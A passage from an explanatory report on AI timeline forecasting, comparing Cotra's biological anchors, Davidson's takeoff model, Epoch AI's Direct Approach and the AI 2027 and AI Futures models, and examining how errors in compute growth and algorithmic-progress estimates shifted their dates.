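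Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She thought models trained on short problems could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the work people do, by economic value. In customer service, one of her examples, a developer could train a model on general text, adjust it using transcripts of real calls, and then improve it with customers' ratings. A call might last a few minutes, but most of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with almost every word.

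The argument for a long horizon is that transformative AI may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years. If so, a developer might have to let the model act for a subjective year or more before learning whether it had done well. Cotra listed ways that researchers might shorten an apparently long horizon, but no experiment in 2020 could show whether they would work for a transformative system, so the horizon length, the most important number in the model, was a judgment.

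### From anchors to probabilities

The other anchors widen the range. Cotra's median was about 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor and about 10⁴¹ for evolution. Covering that difference of 13 orders of magnitude would take 19 years at 5× growth a year, or 33 years at 2.5×.

Cotra gave each of her six anchors a probability, spread that probability over a range of FLOP values, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the weighted average of the chances under each anchor.

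A two-anchor example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose one anchor has a median of 10³¹ FLOP and the other 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If the lower anchor gets 60% of the weight and the higher one 40%, the chance of transformative AI reaches 50% once developers can afford about 10³³ FLOP. With equal weights, it reaches 50% at 3 × 10³⁴. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the lower anchor to the higher one raises the median by 1.6 orders of magnitude. That delays the median date by 2.3 years if the compute developers can afford grows 5× a year, or by four years if it grows 2.5× a year.

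Cotra also estimated when developers could afford each amount of computing. Epoch AI's guide to her report lists the three trends involved: better algorithms, cheaper computing and greater willingness to spend. She assumed better algorithms would halve the requirement for the lifetime anchor every 3.5 years, up to a hundredfold reduction, and the requirement for the evolution anchor every two years, up to a 100,000-fold reduction. At those rates, the improvements would stop after 23 and 33 years, respectively. Sevilla later estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year, which would halve requirements every seven or eight months.

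Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. For 2036, it gave a 2% chance with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive inputs. Two years later she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the online post announcing her report, Cotra cautioned that many inputs were not pinned down and that the report might contain errors. One commenter nevertheless compared her framework to a climate model, and other methods of AI forecasting to extending a line through past temperatures. He argued that people should derive their forecasts from versions of her framework, even if they disagreed with her, rather than average its answer with those of other methods. Someone who thought that data was the real bottleneck, for example,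 could raise the compute requirement and replace algorithmic progress with a trend in data collection.

That flexibility makes the framework useful for locating a disagreement, but the framework alone does little to determine the date. The commenter thought the compute requirement should be substantially lower than Cotra's. The physicist Jennifer Lin made a related objection in a 2022 review that Sarma and colleagues cite, arguing that the calculation may do little to change the minds of people who start with different beliefs about the key inputs.

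Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to the anchors in 2021, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, replied to sceptics in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. On this view, the evolution anchor is useful as a generous upper limit even if the brain is a poor guide to the exact requirement, though it would not help anyone choose between 2035 and 2050.

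### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, AI does nothing to speed up its own development. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added that link in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model runs in a loop:

1. Developers train a model with more effective compute than the last one.
2. The new model can do a larger share of the tasks that people do, including research tasks.
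3. Chips and algorithms improve faster because AI is doing some of the research, and investors spend more because AI is more valuable.
4. Effective compute grows faster, and developers train the next model.

The model can give a date for human-level AI, but Davidson was mainly interested in takeoff, which he defined as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second system would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of the first. If effective compute grew 5× a year, that increase would take 5.7 years. His median takeoff was about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance that it would take less than one. A 10,000-fold increase in three years requires average growth of about 22× a year, so much of the growth behind his median comes from the feedback and the extra spending.

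The strength of the feedback depends on how easily AI can replace human researchers. In the simplest case, people must complete research tasks one after another, and AI does some of them instantly. If AI takes over 20% of the work, the project finishes 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it finishes twice as fast, at 90% ten times as fast and at 99% a hundred times as fast. Most of the speedup comes near the end of automation, and any task that AI cannot do limits it. In Davidson's equations, extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for the slow ones, but there are still bottlenecks.

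According to Sarma and colleagues, a timeline model's output depends mostly on judgments about how fast AI automates research and where that automation stops. Better chips and algorithms matter too, but forecasters can check those against long records. The automation rate has a much shorter record, and people's impressions of it are unreliable. In a randomised trial published in 2025 by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but the trial is still a reason to distrust estimates based on asking researchers how much AI helps them.

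Even an accurate measurement might not settle the question. Sarma and colleagues point out that research may need more and more automation just to keep its current pace, because new ideas get harder to find. If so, AI's share of research could rise rapidly while progress stays steady instead of accelerating. People who expect persistent bottlenecks in hardware or data can accept Davidson's framework and still predict a slow takeoff.

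### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published in 2023, estimates the compute requirement from the behaviour of language models rather than from the brain. Language models learn to predict the next token, and their average error, called the loss, falls as compute increases, following formulas called scaling laws. Some loss will always remain, because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next. The rest, called the excess loss, measures how much the model's text differs from human text.

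The smaller the excess, the more text a judge has to read to tell the two apart:

length of text needed ≈ constant ÷ excess loss

If no judge could distinguish a model's output from a scientist's over the length of a research paper, the model could presumably do the intellectual work of writing such papers. The compute needed to train such a model is therefore an estimate of the compute needed to automate research. Epoch AI treated this estimate as an upper limit, since developers may find ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating human writing that closely.

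The method is very sensitive to the length of text. Under a widely used scaling law from 2022, excess loss shrinks roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. A model therefore needs 10^(1 ÷ 0.15) times as much compute, or about 4.6 million times, to stay indistinguishable over ten times as much text. That is 6.7 orders of magnitude, which would take 9.5 years if compute grew 5× a year.

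The forecaster has to estimate how much text is enough and how perceptive the judges are. A paper might be the right length for automating research, but a project that takes several years involves far more writing and thinking than its final paper. The formula also assumes an ideal judge who makes full use of every clue. If real experts need ten times as much text as that judge, a developer can stop training much earlier, and the training compute requirement falls by 6.7 orders of magnitude. Either estimate can move the date by more than the growth trend is likely to.

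With its original settings, the interactive version of the Direct Approach gave a median of about 2033 for transformative AI, roughly 19 years earlier than Cotra's, even though both models divide a compute gap by a growth rate. The Direct Approach improves on Cotra's model by using measurements of real models instead of estimates of the brain. But those measurements come from training runs much smaller than the ones it forecasts, and it also assumes that a system good enough at imitating existing papers could produce new discoveries.

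### The timeline model behind *AI 2027*

More recent models start from what AI systems can do instead of how much compute they need. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch wrote its accompanying timeline forecast. They estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the programming work of a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineers.

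One of their two methods extended the trend in time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete. The division has the same form as before:

time to wait = number of doublings needed × time per doubling

The forecaster chooses the horizon a superhuman coder would need, counts the doublings from the current horizon, and multiplies that number by the doubling time. Lifland and his co-authors also allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. They gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" path, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

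In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model that focused mainly on this superexponential path. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length.

Oddly, the superexponential forecast hardly responds to what current systems can do, so it makes little use of the evidence about them. If the current horizon is five hours and a superhuman coder needs one of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, getting there takes 8.6 doublings, or 30 months on the superexponential path. If the current horizon were a thousand times shorter, at 18 seconds, the wait would be only 13 months longer. The same change would add 50 months if the doubling time stayed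 at five months.

titotal also argued that Lifland and his co-authors had little evidence for this particular curve, that it fitted the past data poorly, and that a graph used to promote the forecast did not show the curve the model actually used. He did not object to people building rough models. He objected to presenting them as rigorous enough to plan around.

Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of these criticisms, including the one about the graph, and made corrections. But they still argued that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. They reasoned that people can keep working on a project for as long as it lasts, so an AI that matched them on projects of every length would have an unlimited time horizon. A constant doubling time would never produce one, so the doublings must eventually get shorter. They also thought that going from one-day to two-day tasks might require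 more new skills than going from one-month to two-month tasks. After the corrections, they still considered an early arrival plausible.

The argument about unlimited horizons is good if AI eventually matches people at everything, but it shows only that the curve must bend at some point. The forecast also depended on when the bend begins and how sharp it is, and the 10% figure was a guess about both. The critique is more convincing on this point, though it doesn't show that the early dates were wrong. A slower curve would give later dates, but the data so far can't rule out either curve.

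### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It combines a time-horizon trend with the kind of feedback that Davidson modelled. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company. Later milestones include an AI that can automate all AI research.

In these models, how fast algorithms improve depends on the compute available for experiments, the amount of programming labour, and research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute, which determines the time horizon. As the horizon gets longer, AI does more of the programming, and later it also improves research taste. Even fully automating programming speeds up research by only a limited amount, because the company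 still needs chips to run its experiments.

The forecasters have to judge how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he cut the required horizon from three years to one.

A simplified calculation that leaves out feedback suggests how large that part was. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR estimated that the best model it had tested by December 2025 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach longer horizons from there, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours. It uses doubling times of seven months, METR's long-run figure, and four months, which represents a faster recent pace.

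| Required time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 year | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |

Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, which saves 11 months if the doubling time is seven months and 6 months if it is four. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, so other changes must have contributed at least seven months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four has a larger effect in this table, bringing the date forward by two years or more.

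No experiment supports the choice of one year or three as the required horizon. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear way to check the result, while work inside a company involves unclear goals, old code and colleagues who change their minds. An AI that could complete year-long test tasks might therefore fail at much shorter pieces of real work, which is a reason to require a longer horizon. But a company can divide a large project into many short tasks and have AI do them in parallel, which is a reason to require a shorter one.

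Kokotajlo and Lifland enter their own values for the main inputs into the same model and get different dates. This is more useful than quoting one median as the model's forecast, because it shows which input they disagree about.

### How sensitive are the models, and has anyone checked them?

The medians in these models range from 2028 to 2052, but they are for different events. An automated coder could exist several years before AI transforms the economy, and Davidson's main result is a duration rather than a date. Even so, changing the inputs to a single model can produce gaps just as large.

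Sarma and colleagues call these models extremely sensitive and say that modest changes in assumptions about the brain can shift Cotra's dates by decades. The size of the shift depends on the growth rate. At 5× a year, a tenfold increase in the compute requirement delays the date by 1.4 years, so a 20-year delay would require an increase of 14 orders of magnitude. At 1.5× a year, which might be realistic once spending on AI can no longer rise much faster than the economy, a tenfold increase delays the date by 5.7 years, so 3.5 orders of magnitude are enough for a 20-year delay. Errors in the requirement therefore shift distant dates the most.

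The same report says that applying more recent trends to these models gives central estimates around 2030. Sarma and colleagues also find that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved earlier, and they treat this agreement as evidence. But the methods are not fully independent. Davidson built on Cotra's framework, the Direct Approach and the AI Futures Model both depend on trends in training compute, and people who answer surveys or bet on prediction markets can read all of these models. A mistake in a widely shared trend would therefore move many of the forecasts together. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

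They also found that no one had systematically replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model. Single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and other researchers have seldom tried to rebuild them, look for coding errors or test different assumptions. This finding comes from experts' knowledge of the field rather than a systematic search, and language models wrote most of the report's first drafts, although the human authors checked the claims and citations. The finding does fit the history of the *AI 2027* forecast, whose authors corrected problems that an outside critic had found.

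That critique was possible because the forecasters had published their code. Cotra published hers too, with spreadsheets for her best-guess, conservative and aggressive inputs, so anyone can change a number and see how the date changes. But changing the inputs doesn't test the model's structure. To test that, an independent team would have to build its own model from the same evidence and compare the results. If the two teams disagreed, they could trace the difference to a particular factor or link.

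## Which factors did past AI forecasts get wrong?

Nobody can check Cotra's and Davidson's dates yet, but both models depend on growth rates, and several years of data on those rates now exist. John Crox compared Davidson's rates with newer figures from Epoch AI in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025). The blogger Scott Alexander used Crox's work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report.

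They agree that the main error in both models was assuming much slower growth in effective compute than has occurred. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. He estimates that the models required about twelve orders of magnitude of growth. That takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or 21.6 years, at the expected rate and 11.7 years at the actual one. Counting from 2020, the forecast date moves from about 2042 to about 2032.

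### Spending, chip prices and training time

The 3.6 may be a mistake. Using Epoch AI's figures, Alexander gives the same number for the growth of physical compute alone, then multiplies it by 3.0 for algorithmic progress to get 10.7. Crox says Davidson's model started with effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, when the real figure was about 12-fold. At 2.5-fold growth, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years. That is closer to Cotra's median of 2052, although neither model kept growth constant.

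Crox also lists the settings behind the 2.5, so the factors can be compared one by one. The training time figures come from the Epoch AI trends described earlier.

| Factor | Davidson's starting growth per year | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips for training | 1.9× | 2.5–2.6× |
| Computing per dollar | slow growth | 1.35–1.6× |
| Training time | not included | 1.4–1.5× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.23× | 3× |

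The 1.9 combines 3% growth in the world economy, 19% growth in the share of it spent on chips, and 55% growth in the share of chips used for training. Alexander thinks both forecasters came close on spending and chip prices, and more or less predicted the data-centre boom. Davidson does less well in the table, where the gap between 1.9 and 2.5 compounds to a factor of about 4 over five years.

Neither forecaster included training time. They needed to if "spending" means the value of the chips a developer buys, because a longer run then gets more computing from the same money. They didn't need to if it means the cost of one run, which already rises with the run's length. The later spending figures in the table are for the cost of a run, so multiplying all four rows together would count training time twice and exaggerate growth.

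Later estimates of compute growth are also inconsistent. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's figures for growth in spending (2.6-fold) and in computing per dollar (1.35-fold) multiply to 3.5-fold, while its published figure for growth in physical compute was 4.6-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5-fold for the models that used the most compute. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 3.5-fold to 5-fold, compared with the roughly 2-fold growth implied by Davidson's settings.

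This table shows how long twelve orders of magnitude of growth would take when one input at a time is corrected, using each writer's own totals. Alexander says the two forecasters assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year, or 1.3-fold.

| Input corrected | Growth, Alexander's totals | Years | Growth, Crox's totals | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2.5× | 30.2 |
| Physical compute | 4.7× | 17.9 | 4.9× | 17.4 |
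| Algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 13.1 | 6.1× | 15.3 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 | 12× | 11.1 |

Algorithmic progress was the bigger error in both versions. The gap was much larger in Alexander's numbers, where correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the forecast most of the way to the final answer. In Crox's numbers, correcting physical compute shortens the timeline by almost as much.

Crox also ran Davidson's full model with the new growth rates, which moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he needed a second change, which he calls more debatable. He guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, from which he calculated that full automation would take about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. Davidson had assumed 10³⁶. The two changes together gave late 2028, and his headline date of 2030 is an average over scenarios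 that range from 2026 to 2035. Alexander writes that Epoch AI's numbers moved the model to 2030, but those numbers account for only about half of the change.

### Why algorithmic progress was the weakest input

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main parts of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of image classifiers, which are programs that label what is in a picture. They retrained six classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, a leading classifier from 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six, the compute required halved every 16 months, which is algorithmic progress of about 1.7-fold a year.

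Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI than researchers had made on classifiers. They could optimise classifiers directly for a simple, well-defined test, but nobody could do that for transformative AI, which did not exist. A transformative system might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement. She assumed that the compute required would halve every two to three and a half years, which is an efficiency gain of 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

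These adjustments explain less than a third of the error on a log scale. If she had used the study's unadjusted 1.7, she would still have been far below 3. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while frontier AI still had plenty of room for improvement.

The choice of study mattered as well as the choice of field. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that progress in computer vision had been 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80% range of about 1.8 to 6. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses that figure, with a separate multiplier in case other kinds of AI improve at a different rate. If Cotra had been able to use 2.5, Alexander's expected total would have been 6.9-fold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 14 years.

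### Why it is still hard to measure

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They infer it from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. A simple version looks like this:

score = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × years + constant

Here a is how many points a model's test score gains from ten times more compute, and b is how many points models gain each year with compute held fixed. Without better methods, developers would need 10^(b ÷ a) times more compute to gain b points, and that factor is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

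The answer is extremely sensitive to a. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has been rising by about 15 points a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Suppose compute grows 5-fold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude:

- If ten times more compute adds 15 points, compute explains 10.5 of the 15 points gained each year. The other 4.5 imply algorithmic progress of 2-fold.
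- If it adds 10 points, compute explains 7, and the other 8 imply 6-fold.
- If it adds 5 points, compute explains 3.5, and the other 11.5 imply 200-fold.

The remainder also includes better training data, any tuning that helps a model on benchmarks but not on real work, and differences between companies. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, describes a problem of this last kind with his own 2024 estimate. His statistical model assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

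Ho's article collects the main estimates of algorithmic progress. His 2024 paper with colleagues found 3-fold a year. He and other colleagues later found 6-fold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and 10-fold when they looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, got 16-fold and 60-fold from the same data in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

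| Estimate | Yearly rate | Range | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64 | Pre-training only, 2012–2023, with a statistical model |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2–40 | Mostly pre-training, with a statistical model |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50 | Scores combined across benchmarks, with a statistical model |
| The same paper, direct comparison | 10× | 2–400 | Newer models that match older ones with less compute |
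| MIRI | 16× or 60× | 2–200 around Scher's own guess of 20× | The most compute-efficient models of 2023–2025, including post-training |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 2–50 | All training, by judgment |

The ranges are mostly 95% intervals, but Scher's and Ho's guesses have 80% intervals.

Scher chose a series of scores on a capability index and, for each score, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. His 60-fold figure is an average weighted by how much he trusted each line. A commenter on the full version accepted that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls 16-fold to 26-fold a year, but thought that such figures overstated algorithmic progress.

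Scher calls what he measured catch-up progress because it concerns how little compute developers need to reproduce an existing capability. They can often reproduce one by distilling a larger model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute to train. Such savings don't help a developer build something more capable than the larger model, so they don't belong in a timeline model. If effective compute had grown by a factor of 3.6 × 60 a year since 2020, it would have covered twelve orders of magnitude in 5.1 years, and AGI would have arrived in 2025.

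Summaries for policymakers can hide these differences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put progress at 3-fold or 4-fold a year, but their agreement is weaker than it looks because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on the falling price of using open models.

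The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on how fast compute is growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained language models of older and newer designs and found that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. They estimate that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the Transformer, and a better balance between parameters and training data. The evidence for this is thin, because they extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest experiments.

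If they are right, a forecaster can't treat compute growth and algorithmic progress as separate. Ho works out that their results imply algorithmic progress of 2.23-fold a year, over a period when compute grew about 4.1-fold a year. If all of that progress came from scaling and compute growth fell to 2-fold a year, algorithmic progress would fall to about 1.5-fold and effective compute would grow 3-fold. A forecaster who kept algorithmic progress at 2.23-fold would expect effective compute to grow 4.5-fold.

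Ho thinks better data is at least as important. If compute efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two designs aren't different enough to explain a gain that large, but he isn't sure that better data and scale together explain it either.

### GPT-5 and the trend in training compute

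Physical compute is much easier to measure, but its trend can also break. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, and Ho says it used about a fifth as much as Grok 4. That would put GPT-5 at about 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth of what OpenAI's old pattern of hundredfold increases predicts.

Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary because post-training compute could not stay small for long. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and further increases would add substantially to the run's total compute. The size of the GPT-6 Astra run suggests that growth may well have resumed.

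The break also distorts estimates of algorithmic progress. In the example above, where ten times more compute adds 10 points, a 15-point rise in a year with no growth in compute implies 32-fold algorithmic progress instead of 6-fold. Comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. Ho treats such figures as outliers, and he doubts that this one reflects real progress in methods.

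### How the *AI 2027* predictions have turned out

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a self-assessment of the predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The errors went in both directions:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
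- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- Total computing capacity was mostly on pace, but the forecasters thought that no company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5.
- AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted. They decided that they had overestimated the speedup at the start, and that by the end of 2025 it had only reached the level they had originally assumed for early 2025.

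The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. METR's measurements were at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that the forecasters used to produce the scenario's dates, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained the error that titotal criticised.

The overall grade also depends on how the forecasters averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so counting every prediction equally gives a pace of 75% (the mean) or 84% (the median). The forecasters preferred to average by category because they were less uncertain about the amount of compute than about what it would achieve. That is sensible, but it affects the forecast. The scenario had AI automating coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until the end of 2027. At 84%, it would take 25 months,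 until May 2027.

A second grading, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90% and used 75% as a working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up, because the forecasters had dropped their old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where SWE-bench Verified had been far behind. They also listed misses that a percentage can't capture. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the survey they had chosen to measure public attention to AI showed no increase.

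The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions, but it published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. Even *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), which criticizes Cotra's model, praised the team for being open about the limits of its approach.

The team now gives the most weight to the speedup from AI, the same factor it had overestimated. It made the change because nobody could say which time horizon an automated coder would need. In a simplified version of the new method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. If today's speedup is instead 1.04, a METR result that he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the gain has to rise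 from 0.04 to 19, which takes 44 months.

### Would a sensitivity analysis have caught the error?

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model in 2022 for using single values for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified these factors as crucial if the model had used ranges instead.

With Cotra's own ranges, a formal analysis would have ranked the compute requirement first, ahead of algorithmic progress. At an expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, raising algorithmic progress from the low end of her settings (1.2-fold a year) to the high end (1.4-fold) shortens the wait for twelve orders of magnitude by only 2.6 years. Her compute requirement was far more uncertain. The medians for her three neural network anchors spanned seven orders of magnitude, which is 12.6 years of growth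 at the same rate.

Even a wider range based on the studies Cotra cited would have left out the 3-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI later found. The halving times in those studies ran from 13 to 36 months, equivalent to 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year. Finding the error would have taken new measurements of language models, and the best clue that they were worth making was Cotra's note about how little time she had spent on algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that note in a critique of the model, but he mainly argued that everything depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result depended on one or two rough guesses.

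### Does fixing the inputs vindicate the model?

Alexander argues that the structure of Cotra's model largely holds up, since her forecast would have looked prescient with two numbers corrected. He is right that an error in an input doesn't discredit a model's structure. He also points out that progress since 2020 has been fairly smooth and has come mostly from more compute, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make her calculation irrelevant, but in Alexander's view none had arrived by 2026.

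But AGI hasn't arrived, so the corrected model is being compared with what people now believe about it. Those beliefs draw on the same trends, so their agreement with the model is weak evidence that it's right. The predicted date also still depends on the compute requirement, which Crox cut by 3.7 orders of magnitude based on one guess about how much research AI could automate. That guess could have been 1% or 10%.

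Errors in the compute requirement may have cancelled out, too. Alexander thinks the shortest and longest horizons Cotra considered were both wrong, and that the most plausible horizon, hours to days, happens to lie near the average of her anchors. He says it is hard to tell whether the method worked or she was lucky.

Newer evidence counts against the structure of Cotra's model, which assumes that a single quantity, effective training compute, determines what an AI system can do. The AI Futures Project still uses that idea, but its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it "increasingly fraught". Since late 2024, models have also improved by using more compute while they answer, and Cotra's model doesn't count that compute.

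Intermediate predictions test a forecast better than its AGI date does, because researchers can check them before AGI arrives. In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and half of them by the end of 2027. To check this, researchers would have to agree on how to measure that share.

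## Do causal models beat ready-made formulas, trend lines and reference classes?

The available evidence doesn't show that causal models are generally more accurate than ready-made formulas, trend lines or reference classes, but they can answer questions that those approaches can't. The record of Cotra's and Davidson's models shows which inputs they got wrong, but not whether another approach would have done better. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that assigns groups of forecasters different approaches to the same questions about AI compute, costs or timelines and scores their answers. The evidence that does exist covers how each approach behaves when people apply it to AI, and how the approaches score on other subjects, mostly geopolitics, finance and sport.

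### Trend lines and the window they fit

METR's time-horizon data are probably the most widely extrapolated series in AI forecasting. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and refitted the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same doubling time as before, 196 days, for the full series since 2019. But the doubling time falls to 131 days if the fit starts in 2023, and to 89 days if it starts in 2024. The change of tasks also affects the result, as the old tasks gave 165 days for the period since 2023, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post on the update.

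The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The model had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks, five doublings short of the target of one working month (167 hours).

| Start of the fitted window | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | September 2027 |
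| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | February 2027 |

The three dates span 17 months, although all use METR's measurements and the same starting model. The gap would be wider for a longer horizon.

A long window contains more data, while a short one reflects current conditions, and the data can't show which matters more. To choose, a forecaster needs a view about why the trend sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses a small causal model, in which the pace will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer increase it so quickly. The tenfold yearly growth in the title implies a doubling time of 110 days rather than 89, so even people who agree that progress sped up in 2024 can extend different trend lines.

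Using the full window has already contributed to forecasts that soon looked too low. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her forecasts for the year, she thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

Forecasters can also go wrong by expecting a trend to flatten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from Wharton that fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and picked a likely path, which the next model released didn't fit. For years, official forecasters of solar power made a similar mistake, predicting that growth in new installations was about to level off.

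*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, concludes that it may be impossible to settle the shape of the curve from the measurements. It also found that the time horizon at 80% success depends on what "80%" means. METR's version is roughly the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. If the task is instead picked at random from those of that length, it may be unusually hard, and the 80% horizon shrinks by about a factor of ten. A tenfold change is 3.3 doublings, so changing the definition moves a forecast by 1.8 years at the slow pace and by 10 months at the fast one.

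### Drawing the curve by hand

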